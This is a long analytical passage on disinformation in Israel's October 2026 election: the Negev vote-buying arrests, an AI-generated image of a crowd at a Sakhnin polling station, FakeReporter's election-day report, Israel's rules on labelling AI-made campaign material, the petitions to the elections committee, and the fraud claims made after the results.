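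Ra'am denied wrongdoing, pointing out that police had arrested the men hours before voting began and nowhere near a polling station. It called the arrests an attempt by a police force under Ben-Gvir's political influence to suppress Arab turnout. Dean Livne, the acting director general of the Central Elections Committee, described the affair as a local case with no parallel elsewhere in the country. But he also said that police had caught people "who tried to bribe voters", treating the suspicion as fact.

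The case went to Lahav 433, the police's national investigations unit, and two days after the election police arrested four more people, three of them school principals. It then weakened quickly in court:

| Date | What happened to the suspects |
|---|---|
| 27 October | Police announce the first three arrests |
| 29 October | Police arrest four more people, who are then released to house arrest |
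| 1 November | A judge frees the doctor, Saif Abu Riash, without conditions |
| 2 November | The same judge lifts the restrictions on one of the four; a higher court keeps Ibrahim al-Garibi in custody for two more days |
| 3 November | The court orders the release of Hussein Masoudin |
| 4 November | The judge frees al-Garibi, the last suspect in custody, without conditions |

Judge Eran Tzabari bluntly criticized the investigation, finding that police had not made the checks needed to test Abu Riash's account and that the suspicion against him had diminished since his arrest. Curiel (2026) reports in *Judge rebukes police over election bribery probe, orders suspect freed without restrictions* that an investigator admitted at the same hearing that officers had searched the doctor's home without a warrant. The investigator argued that they had not needed one because they had fresh intelligence.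 Investigators had also tried to compare the cash with Abu Riash's bank withdrawals but had not finished.

Three days later Tzabari wrote that the investigators had struggled to present evidence against al-Garibi and had taken no further steps since the previous hearing. Ynet quotes a source in the investigation who conceded that a week of work had produced no major breakthrough but said the investigation was continuing.

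The courts differed on the case. The Jerusalem Post's *Israeli court releases suspects in Ra'am vote-buying case invoked by Likud* (2026) reports that Dina Cohen, a district court judge, relied on confidential material and found sufficient grounds to keep al-Garibi in custody for two more days. The releases did not clear the suspects. The headline of the Associated Press' *Most suspects released after Israeli court says no evidence for accusation* (2026) goes further than the ruling of 1 November, in which Tzabari said that the suspicion had weakened but did not say that there was no evidence.

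The purpose of the money remains in dispute. Masoudin's lawyer said that the envelopes in his client's home bore the name of the Islamic Movement, the religious organisation from which Ra'am grew, and that each held 1,000 shekels for a poor family. Another envelope held 12,000 shekels, which Masoudin said was for his son. Police found money in al-Garibi's home, and in his car they found envelopes with Arabic writing, green shirts and flags, and Ra'am ballot slips.

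Identical sums in marked envelopes could be for charity or for buying votes. Finding cash and ballot slips with the same people on the eve of an election gave police a fair reason to investigate. It did not establish that any voter had taken a bribe, and Curiel reports that the election authorities also said this.

The sums were also too small to steal a national election, though buying votes with them would be a crime. At 1,000 shekels an envelope, tens of thousands of shekels would fill a few dozen envelopes. Even if every envelope was a bribe that bought the votes of a large family, that would add up to hundreds of votes, in an election where a seat took about 40,000. Likud nevertheless cited the arrests after the count, when it claimed that the Arab parties had stolen the election.

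### The truck with 8 million shekels

An anonymous Telegram channel with 123,000 followers, "Israel News Without Censorship", claimed that senior Ra'am figures had brought a truck loaded with 8 million shekels in cash to hand out to voters in envelopes. Kahan calls the story a baseless invention.

The Telegram claim was probably easier to believe because it shared some details with the arrests, including the party, the cash and the envelopes. But police had reported tens of thousands of shekels in the homes of three local men, and had not mentioned a truck or any party leaders. The sum on Telegram was at least 80 times what police reported, enough to fill 8,000 envelopes with 1,000 shekels each and make vote-buying look like a national operation.

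Netanyahu is not known to have shared the truck story, but he made one of the same changes to the facts by describing the suspects as senior Ra'am officials. He exaggerated a real police investigation, whereas the truck story has no known basis beyond its resemblance to that investigation.

### Channel 14 before the vote

At 3:10 p.m. on election day, while Israelis were still voting, The Seventh Eye described how Channel 14 had prepared its viewers for the claim of fraud. It said the channel had accused political rivals, cast blame falsely, and undermined trust in the Central Elections Committee and its chairman, Noam Sohlberg. In its view, Netanyahu was now bringing that campaign to its expected peak.

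This differs from the allegation that Arab polling stations are prone to fraud. The Seventh Eye had found that allegation only on i24 in its June and July monitoring. It reported that Channel 14 had mainly been teaching viewers to distrust the people in charge of the election. For viewers who already distrusted them, a crumpled slip might have been enough evidence on election day. Those viewers also had less reason to believe the committee when it said it saw no systematic spoiling.

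In June, The Seventh Eye's *The False Narratives Playbook* (2026), a guide to disinformation in the campaign, argued that lies and smears had come to threaten the possibility of fair elections. On 31 August, The Seventh Eye warned that a "stolen election" campaign was warming up and could break out as soon as the polls closed, and it urged Israel to prepare a plan for the 72 hours after the vote. Netanyahu made the accusation with hours of voting left, when it could still persuade people to go to the polls.

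Likud's campaign material also spread the "stolen election" story. In *כך הפריכו עיתונאים שקרים ומניפולציות לקראת בחירות אוקטובר 2026* ("How journalists refuted lies and manipulations ahead of the October 2026 election"), Taussig (טאוסיג, 2026) cites a television programme on 13 October, two weeks before the vote, in which presenters Noga Nir-Neeman and Gil Tamari rebutted it. Viewers heard the rebuttal before Netanyahu made his accusation, but Channel 14's regular audience may not have been watching.

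The Seventh Eye is not a neutral observer, and routinely calls Netanyahu "the accused prime minister" because of his criminal trial. Its survey of September's broadcasts, like its summer survey, traced more than half of the false or illegitimate narratives to Channel 14, but that total does not show how often the channel talked about election fraud. The September survey also criticised channels 11, 12 and 13 for messages that delegitimised the opposition and the Arab parties, which makes it harder to dismiss as an attack on one pro-Netanyahu station.

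None of this establishes that Channel 14 coordinated its reports with Netanyahu. He could have shared what suited him from a channel that often produced such material. Channel 14 continued with the subject after the vote. Zommer (זומר, 2026), in *שלוש פעמים פרסם ״דסק התחקירים״ של ״עד כאן״ וערוץ 14 את אותו סרטון* ("Three times Ad Kan's 'investigations desk' and Channel 14 published the same video"), reports that the channel and the group Ad Kan used one video from a polling station in Rahat three times, with a different story each time.

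## FakeReporter's report on the day after the vote

FakeReporter published its report on Wednesday 28 October. Ynet had an article about it online by 6:40 p.m., less than 21 hours after the polls closed. That article, by Kahan, is the main source for the report's contents. Kahan calls the report a comprehensive study of disinformation on social media on election day, and writes that the misleading posts, spread by politicians, influencers and media outlets, received more than 3 million views in total.

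How FakeReporter chose the posts is less clear. It probably relied on its volunteers to flag them, as it usually does, because a systematic search of several platforms would have taken longer. Volunteers tend to notice posts that are popular or that annoy them. The report can therefore show that particular posts were misleading, but not what share of the day's political content was misleading or which camp produced most of the misleading posts.

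### The findings

Six findings stand out in Kahan's account:

| Finding | Who spread it | What kind of item it was |
|---|---|---|
| A crowd at a polling station in Sakhnin | Channel 14, Netanyahu | AI-made image |
| A truck with 8 million shekels for voters | An anonymous Telegram channel | False text |
| Spoiled slips of right-wing parties | Channel 14, Netanyahu | Photograph that did not support the claim |
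| Sheikh Mowafaq Tarif telling Druze to vote Likud | An X account | Genuine message given a false meaning |
| Use of Shiri Bibas's likeness | Unclear | Unclear |
| A network linked to Iran | Accounts in the network | Suspected foreign activity |

Kahan begins his summary by saying that the prime minister distributed AI-generated images, but he describes only one in detail, the image of the Sakhnin crowd. Inventing the truck and misquoting the sheikh did not require an image generator, and both stories would have been just as easy to spread ten years earlier.

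The BBC's investigation supports the finding about the crowd, and the Central Elections Committee's midday statement supports the one about the slips.

### Sheikh Tarif's message of thanks

Tarif is the spiritual leader of Israel's Druze, an Arabic-speaking religious minority. An X account called "Melukadim News" claimed that he had told the Druze to vote for Likud. The story was old and already discredited. It distorted a real message in which Tarif had thanked Netanyahu for helping the Druze in Syria. The account's name means "united" and shares a root with "Likud", but that does not show that the party runs the account.

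A reader who looked for the source could have found the sheikh's real words of thanks and taken them as confirmation. But thanking a prime minister is not endorsing his party, let alone ordering a community to vote for it. The story was probably more persuasive to readers outside the Druze community, because Druze voters could ask people close to the sheikh what he had said.

### The likeness of Shiri Bibas

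Gunmen from Gaza abducted Shiri Bibas and her two small sons from their kibbutz on 7 October 2023, and all three died in captivity. The family became one of the best-known symbols of the attack in Israel. Kahan lists the use of Shiri Bibas's likeness among the report's main findings.

His summary does not say who used it, for which side, or whether AI was involved. These details matter because a party that put a genuine photograph of Bibas beside a slogan might offend people without telling them anything false. An artificial video in which she asked for votes would attribute political views to a dead woman who could not disown them. In July, Netanyahu's team could deny that the young man in its video was Gal Eisenkot, but anyone who uses Bibas's name or recognisable face cannot make a similar denial.

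### The network linked to Iran

Kahan also mentions network infrastructure linked to Iran, which the summary above his article describes as suspected Iranian interference. The suspicion was plausible. Shortly before the vote, Shin Bet, Israel's domestic security agency, had fake social media accounts removed after consulting the State Attorney's cyber department and the Central Elections Committee. Shin Bet said that a foreign influence campaign was trying to sow division and weaken national resolve. *Iran-Linked Accounts Pose as Israelis Before Vote, Researchers Say* (Rad, 2026) adds that researchers expected the period after the polls closed to be the riskiest.

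However, "linked to Iran" can mean anything from shared servers to similar wording. Two weeks before the election, Blizovsky (בליזובסקי, 2026) discussed this problem in *לא רק דיפ־פייק* ("Not only deepfakes"), using the example of FakeReporter's investigation of the pro-Ben-Gvir accounts. He argued that timing, similar messages and which accounts follow each other can support a suspicion that a network is organised, but do not prove who ordered or paid for it.

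Neither of two other press stories about Iran and the election confirms FakeReporter's finding. Walla (2026), in *דיווח: איראן ניסתה להתערב בבחירות בישראל* ("Report: Iran tried to interfere in Israel's election"), cited Iranian sources who said that Tehran had set up cyber groups to attack election systems and was considering recruiting agents involved in the process. Walla noted that there was no evidence of any effect on the results. Attacking election systems is also very different from posing as Israelis on social media.

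The other story is closer to FakeReporter's subject. Radio Farda (2026), a Persian-language broadcaster, summarised a report by the newspaper Haaretz about a network of fake Iranian accounts that encouraged Israelis to support Netanyahu on election day. Nothing establishes that this was the network in FakeReporter's report. The phrase "fake Iranian accounts" could mean that people in Iran ran the accounts, or that people elsewhere pretended to be Iranians who admired Netanyahu.

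It is also hard to tell whom a foreign network helps. The "Daniel Omer" post, which wished Netanyahu dead, helped his supporters, and an Iranian account that praised him could embarrass him. So the finding does not count for or against either Israeli camp unless FakeReporter also established what the network posted and how Israelis received it.

### Where the 3 million views came from

The Sakhnin post alone had more than 2 million views, roughly two thirds of the total. Both the post's count and the total are minimums, so the share could be somewhat higher or lower.

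Netanyahu's post about the slips had hundreds of thousands more views. Even if that means only 200,000, his two posts together had at least 2.2 million. If the overall total was close to 3 million, they accounted for nearly three quarters of it, and possibly almost all. The other findings would then have had at most 800,000 views combined.

The truck story probably contributed little. If each of the Telegram channel's 123,000 followers saw it once, those views would make up about 4% of the total. Forwarded copies could have added more, but it would have taken a very large number of them to come near Netanyahu's reach.

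Judging by the numbers, most of the exposure to disinformation came from one politician with a very large audience, who shared two reports from one television channel. Without those two posts, FakeReporter would have had a much smaller story about an invented truck, a misquoted sheikh and some suspicious accounts. Kahan's statement that disinformation "flooded" social media could therefore mislead, because it suggests many false posts from many sources.

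Kahan also calls the scare campaign about Arab turnout "orchestrated". Coalition lawmakers and a Channel 14 presenter shared Netanyahu's post, but they did so openly, and allies often share their leader's posts. The sharing alone does not show that they coordinated, though they may have.

In a review of the parties' use of AI for the newspaper Globes, *בחירות ה־AI הראשונות הסתיימו. מה למדנו מהן?* ("The first AI election is over. What did we learn from it?"), Einhorn (אינהורן, 2026) found that those who published more did not always get more attention. Likud's lead in the number of AI posts is therefore weak evidence of how many people saw them. A single picture on the prime minister's account could reach more people than hundreds of posts by minor candidates.

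### Views, beliefs and votes

The 3 million views can't be converted into a share of Israel's 7,331,981 eligible voters. One person may have seen several of the posts, some viewers may not have been eligible to vote, and the total combines platforms that count views by different rules.

In other ways the total is too low, because it probably leaves out people who saw a screenshot in a family WhatsApp group, heard the claim on television or read about the picture in a news story. A post with few views could also matter if it reached the right people, as the Tarif story might have among Druze voters.

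Blizovsky distinguishes four things that people reporting on AI in elections often confuse: what the technology can do, documented use of it, coordinated distribution, and a proven effect on voters. Most published cases, he writes, show only one of the first three. The Sakhnin picture is a documented use of AI, and the Iranian network, if FakeReporter was right about it, is a case of coordinated distribution, but neither has been proven to have affected voters.

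His clearest example comes from the United States. In 2024, thousands of New Hampshire voters received phone calls that imitated President Joe Biden's voice and told them to skip the primary and save their vote for the general election. The purpose of the calls was clear, but one cannot tell from the number of calls how many people stayed home because of them.

The effect of the Sakhnin picture is harder to work out, because Netanyahu wanted people to vote and most of them were going to vote anyway. Some of his followers had voted before they saw the post, and others already planned to vote that evening. The post changed the vote only if it brought out people who would otherwise have stayed at home or kept others away. Turnout was already at a record level by noon, so a later rise among right-wing voters would not show that the picture had caused it.

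Even a good estimate of the post's effect would not isolate the effect of the falsehood. Netanyahu issued the same warning several times that day without the picture, and Arab turnout really had risen. A Likud voter might have gone to the polls because of the warning and paid little attention to the picture. To separate the two effects, researchers would have to compare voters who saw the warning with the picture to similar voters who saw it without. FakeReporter's total does not measure effects on voters. Kahan describes the campaigns as attempts to sway opinion, intimidate voters and undermine trust in the results, which is a judgement about what the people behind them wanted.

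### False claims against Likud

The false claims about the crowd, the spoiled slips and the sheikh's supposed instruction clearly served Likud, and the one about the truck hurt Ra'am. The Iranian network and the use of Bibas's likeness could have hurt either side.

FakeReporter had at least one claim against Likud to consider. Shortly after voting began at 7 a.m., Bennett's party, B'Yachad, complained to the Central Elections Committee that Likud representatives at polling stations were using an app to track who had voted. By 8:25 a.m., Ynet had reported the committee's response that the claim was untrue.

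The accusation was serious because party representatives serve on the committees that staff polling stations, where voters have to identify themselves. A representative who passed on names would let a party work out which of its supporters had not yet voted and urge them to vote. The Central Elections Committee forbids all party representatives from passing on names, with or without an app. Likud denied any wrongdoing. It said it had set up booths outside polling stations, where voters could volunteer the information, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Bennett’s party alleges Likud used Elector app at polling stations*.

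The committee called the claim untrue, but the reason it gave was only that it had no reports of such activity "as of now," less than an hour and a half into a 15-hour voting day. It did know of one incident in Yarhiv, a cooperative village, where a polling station committee member had taken photographs. She stopped after somebody explained the rules to her.

B'Yachad then filed a second complaint, saying its representatives had reported the use of Elector, a campaign app, at polling stations in a Lower Galilee village that it did not name. The Jerusalem Post's story, last updated at 10:14 a.m., did not report a ruling on this complaint.

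The tracking claim and the claim about spoiled slips both alleged a broad scheme on the basis of scattered reports, and the committee answered each by saying it had seen no sign of one so far. If that answer was enough reason for FakeReporter to list Netanyahu's slip post, it was nearly enough reason to list the tracking claim too. "Unproven" would have been a more accurate label than "false" for both claims.

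There are also reasons to treat the two claims differently. Netanyahu's post had hundreds of thousands of views, while the reach of the tracking claim is unknown. B'Yachad took its accusation to the body that could investigate it. If FakeReporter favoured widely seen posts, it would have had good reason to include the claim about the slips and leave out the one about the app.

Even an honest selection might well have leaned against Netanyahu's camp, because he had by far the largest audience of anyone on the list. The summer survey by The Seventh Eye leaned the same way, with Channel 14 far ahead of its rivals. But The Seventh Eye had published its list of narratives before it began checking broadcasts, so readers could compare the list with its findings. If FakeReporter had announced before election day what would qualify a post for its report, readers could have checked whether the tracking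 claim qualified.

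## Reactions to the posts and the rules that applied

The Joint List called the picture of the crowd a fabrication while Arab citizens still had more than five hours to vote, a day before FakeReporter did. Netanyahu was addressing Likud supporters, but the Joint List was concerned about the effect on its own. According to EconoTimes, it argued that the image could make Arab turnout look high enough to discourage some people from voting. Haberler reported a harsher accusation, that Netanyahu shared the image to mislead Arab voters.

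The harsher version is hard to support. Netanyahu was writing in Hebrew and asking people to vote Likud, and an alarming crowd served that purpose whether or not any Arab citizen saw it. The milder version describes a plausible side effect, but Arab turnout still reached a level that Zoubi (2026) calls historic. His +972 Magazine article, *How Ben Gvir and Smotrich helped drive historic Arab voter turnout*, gives two of Netanyahu's ministers part of the credit: "Israel's far right brought national politics into every Arab home." If he is right, messages meant to frighten right-wing voters also gave Arab citizens a reason to vote.

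Arab politicians objected to different things. Tibi disputed the impression that Arab turnout was very high, while telling voters that a strong turnout would "pave the way for an alternative government". Sami Abu Shehadeh of Balad was happy with the queues and attacked the people warning about them. In a post quoted by Ya Libnan, he asked what they were afraid of and complained of "all these inciting messages from the petty racists", naming Ben-Gvir and Netanyahu.

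Abu Shehadeh's complaint does not depend on whether the pictures were genuine. By 30 October the Joint List was making a similar complaint, according to Middle East Monitor's *Arab Joint List accuses Netanyahu of incitement following Israeli election results* (2026). The incitement charge covers much more of what Netanyahu wrote on election day than the fabrication charge, which applies to one or at most two pictures.

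### The rest of the opposition

Eisenkot, Bennett, Lapid and Golan are not known to have commented on the picture, though Eisenkot and Golan had both responded to Netanyahu's image of a mushroom cloud two days earlier. On election day, Netanyahu's rivals were busy getting out their own voters. They may also have seen that spending the afternoon defending Arab turnout would help him persuade the public that they depended on Arab votes.

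Opposition politicians later commented on the arrests in the Negev. The Jerusalem Post's *Opposition accuses Benjamin Netanyahu of ‘blood libel’ over Ra’am Election Day arrests* quotes the Arab politician Yosef Jabareen, who called the affair a "despicable blood libel". The dispute followed a report by N12, Channel 12's news service, about the role played by Netanyahu's chief of staff, Ido Norden. The Prime Minister's Office called the report "false" and said that Norden had only put a source with criminal information in touch with the police.

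Among civil-society groups, FakeReporter addressed the posts directly. The Association for Civil Rights in Israel contacted the Central Elections Committee that day about a different problem, slow polling stations in Arab towns.

### No known defence of the picture

Netanyahu, Likud and Channel 14 are not known to have corrected or defended the picture. EconoTimes published the Joint List's accusation without a reply from any of them.

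Likud returned to the subject of Arab voters the next day with a more serious allegation. *Netanyahu's Likud accuses Arab parties of election fraud, demands police probe* (Azulay, 2026) reports that the party alleged bribery, intimidation of voters and irregularities at Arab polling stations. Ynet's English site published that story at 5:52 p.m., and 48 minutes later its Hebrew site published Kahan's article on FakeReporter's findings.

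Netanyahu could reasonably have defended his warning that Arab turnout was unusually high, because it was true. Azulay's article attributes the Arab parties' gains in the Knesset to that surge in turnout. A supporter could add that Netanyahu had relied on a television channel's report, and that the picture merely illustrated something that was really happening.

That argument applies mostly to his words. It is a weaker defense of the picture, because he did not present it as an illustration. Reuters reported that day that he had published an image "that he said showed Arabs" waiting to vote. His reliance on Channel 14 is a fair excuse for sharing the report, but a weaker one for leaving the picture uncorrected after a rival party had publicly called it fabricated. He and Likud had reacted quickly in July, when, as i24NEWS reported, they released a new version of the Eisenkot video after viewers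 objected to the young man in it.

The post about ballot slips is easier to defend, because checking the slips was sound advice, but Netanyahu and Channel 14 are not known to have replied to the Central Elections Committee's midday statement either.

### X and Community Notes

It is unclear whether X put a label or a Community Note on either post, or whether both stayed online. The day after the vote, FakeReporter reported that the Sakhnin post had more than 2 million views, so any removal came too late to matter much.

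Community Notes are corrections that X users write and rate. X shows a note to everyone only when enough raters who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. That makes the system slow on partisan subjects, and a post on election day has only a few hours to influence the vote.

Even a successful note may not address the imagery in a post. The one under Netanyahu's "masks" video in the spring corrected his political record on Abbas but did not address the footage. The New Arab called that correction "racist" as well. A note under the Sakhnin post might likewise have included the true turnout figures but not the fact that the crowd did not exist.

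### Which outlets led with the image

On election day, some foreign outlets led with the fake picture. The Egyptian newspaper Al-Shorouk ran the headline *اتهامات لنتنياهو باستخدام صورة مزيفة لتحفيز التصويت* (2026) ("Netanyahu accused of using a fake picture to encourage voting"). Other outlets led with the hostility to Arab voters, including the Irish Examiner, which published *Israel's Netanyahu resorting to racist scare tactics in last-ditch effort* (Graham-Harrison, 2026).

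| Outlet | Date | Subject of the headline |
|---|---|---|
| Middle East Monitor | 27 October | Fake image |
| Haberler | 27 October | AI-generated image |
| EconoTimes | 27 October | AI-generated image |
| Al-Shorouk | 27 October | Fake image |
| Reuters | 27 October | Warning about Arab turnout, "racist" tactic |
| Irish Examiner | 27 October | Racist scare tactics |
| Naharnet (AFP) | 27 October | "Trying to steal the election" |
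| Ynet | 28 October | Election-day lies online |

The outlets in the first group are probably less independent of each other than they look. EconoTimes took its story from Anadolu, and Middle East Monitor illustrated its own with an Anadolu photograph. The account on Haberler, a Turkish site, closely matches the one in EconoTimes. Several of these headlines may therefore be based on a single agency report of one party's accusation. Any of the outlets could have reported that the Joint List had called the picture fake without examining the picture.

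Reuters, whose reports newspapers reprint worldwide, mentioned the image but not the accusation. The agency may have filed its story before the Joint List spoke, or been unwilling to repeat a technical claim it had not checked. Reporters could establish the anti-Arab message from Netanyahu's own words, without forensic work.

Election-day stories in The Jerusalem Post and i24NEWS focused on turnout and on how the posts echoed Netanyahu's 2015 warning. Ynet covered the AI picture the next day, once FakeReporter had a finding to report. The Jerusalem Post had earlier published a commentary on AI after the video that seemed to show Eisenkot's dead son. It described "a problem larger than one video or one party" and called the combination of AI and social tension dangerous.

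Some writers treated AI and racism as one story. Mendel (2026), in *Bibi’s last card was fear*, written from Britain while the votes were being counted, argued that the two had defined Netanyahu's campaign. He feared that far-right politicians elsewhere would copy it if it worked. He illustrated his essay with an AI picture of his own and said so in the caption. Kennedy's article for Channel 4 News also cited a survey by Israel's Internet Association in which a quarter of Israelis were considering or intending to ask a chatbot how to vote. It went online at about noon on election day, too early to cover the dispute over the crowd.

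### The duty to label AI material

Israel's rules for such pictures were only three months old. The law on campaign material dates from 1959, and in the early summer of 2026 the Knesset was still discussing how the law should regulate digital tools. On 21 June, the Israel Democracy Institute (2026) sent the Knesset's constitution committee an opinion on a bill that included a part on that subject.

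By late July the law contained a section, 2A2, on campaign material that somebody has created or materially altered by digital means. On 26 July the Central Elections Committee published detailed rules under it. Ravia and Hammer (2026), in *Israel Issues Deepfake Disclosure Rules for Election Campaign Publications*, explain how a publisher has to disclose such material:

- The notice is either a sentence or a standard symbol. One symbol marks content made entirely or mostly by digital means, the other marks content that somebody has materially altered.
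- On an image, the lettering must be at least 5% of the picture's height or 10 points, whichever is larger. It must stand out clearly from a plain background.
- A video must carry the notice from beginning to end. An audio clip must have it read out at the start and the finish, at a normal speed and volume.

Anyone who follows these instructions is presumed to have met the duty to disclose. But other legal requirements still apply, including those on accuracy, so a politician cannot make a deceptive picture lawful simply by labelling it.

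If FakeReporter was right, the Sakhnin picture belonged to the first category, content made entirely by digital means. On an image 1,000 pixels high, the notice would have needed letters at least 50 pixels tall. It would have made the picture useless as evidence, since few people would worry about a crowd marked as computer-made. There is no report of such a notice on the picture.

The photograph of the crumpled slip probably needed no notice, because nothing suggests that AI made it.

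### Sharing somebody else's report

It is uncertain whether the duty to label applied to Netanyahu, who shared a picture that Channel 14 had published. Ravia and Hammer describe what a notice must look like but do not discuss people who repost.

Channel 14 could have argued that its report was news, not campaign material. Netanyahu could hardly have said the same of his post if, like his other messages that day, it told people to vote Likud. A candidate who adds such an appeal to a news report makes the report part of his campaign. A duty that applied only to the maker of a picture would also be easy to avoid, because a party could share pictures made by a friendly channel or an anonymous supporter.

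A politician who shares a news report may not know how the channel got its picture. If the law held candidates responsible for every image in the articles they post, they would have to verify each one before sharing. A sensible compromise would require a correction once someone had given the candidate good reason to doubt the picture. Netanyahu had such a reason by 4:47 p.m., but nothing shows that Israeli rules require a correction at that point.

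A private member's bill by the lawmaker Eitan Ginzburg had proposed broader wording. It would have forbidden any "person" to publish an unlabelled election advertisement made or materially altered with AI if a reasonable person might be deceived about the use of AI. This wording applies more clearly to someone who republishes an image than a rule aimed at the image's maker does, although lawyers could still dispute whether sharing a news report amounts to publishing an advertisement. The bill also proposed heavier penalties and would have required advertisements on social networks to disclose the account's location.

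### How a complaint runs

In June, Eisenkot's party tested an older part of the law after Smotrich's Religious Zionism party posted a fabricated video. It showed a realistic Eisenkot shaking hands with Mahmoud Abbas, the president of the Palestinian Authority, before Mansour Abbas joined them. By 26 June, according to the OECD's *AI-Generated Political Video Sparks Election Misinformation Dispute in Israel* (2026), Eisenkot's party had petitioned the Central Elections Committee to have the video removed. An association called Voters in Israel also petitioned.

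Sohlberg ruled on 26 July, the day his committee published the labelling rules. He relied on section 13 of the 1959 law, which forbids unfair interference with a party's campaign. According to Ynet, he reasoned that the scene looked real, had never taken place, and could make voters believe in a nonexistent political link between Eisenkot and Mansour Abbas. A caption mentioned AI editing, but he held that Facebook users would not always notice it. He ordered Smotrich and the party to delete the video from every platform they controlled. Israel National News' *Precedential ruling against AI election ads* (2026) calls the ruling a precedent.

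The complaint succeeded, but the video had circulated for at least a month. Likud's fabricated image of Bennett and Lapid with Arab politicians spread much faster, reaching WhatsApp and Telegram groups within minutes of publication, according to the Israel Democracy Institute's *The Fabricated Bennett/Lapid Image and the New Age of Election Propaganda*. Bennett's side therefore asked for more than removal. Its petition also sought to make Likud publish a clarification that the image was doctored, according to the law firm S. Horowitz's *Deepfake and Election Campaign Law*. Unlike deletion, a clarification can help at least some of the people who have already seen an image.

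Likud used the same procedure against Eisenkot. On 10 July he had posted a 2-minute-15-second video of himself walking past AI-generated soldiers, ruined buildings and a military ceremony. According to Sohlberg's decision (2026), Likud first approached Eisenkot's side directly and received an answer. On 21 July it petitioned for an injunction and an interim order to take the video down while the case was pending. Sohlberg refused the interim order, partly because Likud had waited 11 days, but on 6 August he ruled for Likud and ordered Eisenkot to remove the video and pay the party 5,000 shekels in costs.

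The objection in that case was that the army's uniform belongs to the public, and that candidates may not use public assets to campaign. Nobody alleged that viewers would mistake the scenes for real ones. Eisenkot replied that AI gave him no unfair advantage because all the parties could use it. Sohlberg answered that a generated soldier in uniform is legally the same as an actor in uniform. He also worried that restrictions on campaign methods might restrict political debate, but thought Eisenkot had plenty of other ways to make his point.

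A Walla commentary in August complained that the committee had to spend hours considering whether a cannon in the background of a video was a forbidden use of army property, when it should be dealing with forgeries, bots and deepfakes. The criticism is fair about priorities, but Sohlberg has to decide the petitions that parties bring him, according to the law the Knesset has passed.

On 1 October he found another of Smotrich's AI videos in very bad taste but did not ban it, because he saw "no grounds for disqualification", Ynet reported.

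### A complaint about the election-day posts

There is no known petition against either of Netanyahu's posts, and no known ruling on them. It is unclear whether the Joint List, which made its accusation in public, also took it to Sohlberg.

A petition over the Sakhnin picture would have had a reasonable chance under the July precedent, because the picture, like Smotrich's video, looked real and showed something that had not happened. Interference with a party's campaign would have been harder to show. Smotrich's video showed a named candidate with an ally he did not have, while the Sakhnin picture showed an anonymous crowd doing something lawful. The Joint List could have pointed to the voters it feared would stay at home. Netanyahu could have replied that Arab towns did have long queues, so the picture misled nobody about anything important.

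After the Bennett and Lapid image, the Israel Democracy Institute called for a ban on using such material against political opponents. That ban would not clearly have covered this case either, because the people in the crowd were voters.

The post about the slips would have been even harder to challenge under section 13. It did not accuse a specific party, so no rival could easily claim that the post had interfered with its campaign.

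The larger obstacle was time, since the two successful petitions took 16 days and about a month, and the polls were open for 15 hours. Only an interim order could have removed the picture before the polls closed. Sohlberg's reason for refusing Likud an interim order in July suggests that a party that complained within hours would have had a better chance of getting one. Even then, many people would have seen the post before it was removed, and 5,000 shekels in costs is a small sum for a message with 2 million views.

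## Fraud claims and the approval of the results after the vote

Officials finished counting on Thursday 29 October, and Netanyahu had lost his majority. His bloc won 53 of the 120 seats, Eisenkot's won 48, and the Arab parties won 19 (11 for the Joint List and 8 for Ra'am) (Lidman, 2026, *Israeli officials say elections will stand after Netanyahu claimed Arabs stole vote*). Netanyahu's bloc and the Arab parties did better than in the final television polls, and Eisenkot's allies did worse.

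Netanyahu had warned all day that his rivals would depend on Arab lawmakers, and the result showed he was right. It also gave him a reason to attack Arab votes in particular, because his bloc had five more seats than Eisenkot's if the Arab parties were not counted.

### From a warning to an accusation

*After losing his majority, Netanyahu tries to delegitimize election results* (Ravid, 2026) reports that half of Netanyahu's social media posts on election day cast suspicion on Arab turnout. That day he used the turnout to urge right-wing voters to the polls. On 28 October, Likud began to present it as a sign of crime, saying that the Arab parties had "stolen" the election through bribery and fraud. Its main evidence was the arrests in the Negev. Police said they had no evidence that the election was stolen.

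FakeReporter warned that government supporters, Netanyahu's son Yair among them, were spreading unfounded claims that turnout in Arab towns was "illogical".

Anyone can test part of a fraud claim against the results from each polling station. A station with more votes than registered voters points to an error or fraud. A stuffed ballot box usually produces far higher turnout than at neighbouring stations, with nearly all the extra votes going to one party. Two stations in the same school serve similar streets, so a large gap between their results is a good reason to open the box. Officials can then compare the number of envelopes with the number of names ticked off on the voter register.

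High turnout is weak evidence of fraud by itself, since some ultra-Orthodox cities reached about 85% in 2022. The same is true of a sharp rise in turnout if the previous election's was unusually low. Arab parties had already won 15 seats in 2020, when they ran together.

Such data are good evidence against invented votes but provide almost no evidence about vote buying, because a voter who has taken money is still a registered voter with one envelope.

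### Suspicions of foreign money

On 29 October, Channel 12 published a leaked letter in which Sohlberg ordered the Shin Bet to investigate suspected foreign interference and report within a week. Ravid reports that Israeli media soon named the country as Qatar, which was alleged to have sent money to one of the Arab parties to raise turnout. Qatar denied funding anything meant to influence the election.

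Likud called the letter "an earthquake" and repeated its claim that the election had been stolen. It also said that no Zionist party should cooperate with the Arab parties to form a government. The Shin Bet, however, had described its investigation as "focused and narrowly defined" and said that nobody should use it to cast suspicion on a whole sector of society.

The allegation about Qatari money was new, since Netanyahu's known election-day posts concerned Arab voters, buses and ballot slips. It was also more serious than anything in those posts, because it came from an intelligence agency and the chairman of the elections committee took it seriously. Ravid's sources said the Shin Bet had held the intelligence for weeks before the vote. Yet its director, David Zini, had called the election "safe and secure" on election day.

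On 1 November, Sohlberg, Zini and Attorney General Gali Baharav-Miara said in a joint statement that the election had proceeded normally and the results reflected the will of the voters. Sohlberg added that even if the suspicions were proven, they would not undermine the results as a whole. Likud asked how he could know that while the investigation was still open. The question was fair, although money that helped one party in some towns would not necessarily discredit every vote in the country.

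### The Shin Bet chief and the attorney general

The three officials were soon divided. Ynet reported that by the morning of 4 November, Zini had asked, without presenting evidence, to investigate Mansour Abbas and Ahmad Tibi. Baharav-Miara had also issued a statement against Zini, which Ynet called harsh and unusual. Abbas and Tibi belonged to the two parties whose support Eisenkot needed. An official of the Joint List told i24NEWS that the authorities had not questioned any of its lawmakers.

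Each side could accuse the other of acting politically. Netanyahu appointed Zini, whom Ravid places on the far right. The Likud lawmaker Amit Halevi accused Baharav-Miara of doing "everything in her power to thwart the investigation", and said this made the suspicions more credible. But prosecutors who demand evidence before questioning elected politicians are not necessarily hiding anything.

The Shin Bet's description of the case also changed. On 4 November, it presented intelligence that large sums had entered Israel from abroad and spoke of a widespread phenomenon that might involve thousands of people, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Elections committee finds Israel's election integrity was not compromised*. This is hard to reconcile with its statement six days earlier that the investigation was narrowly defined.

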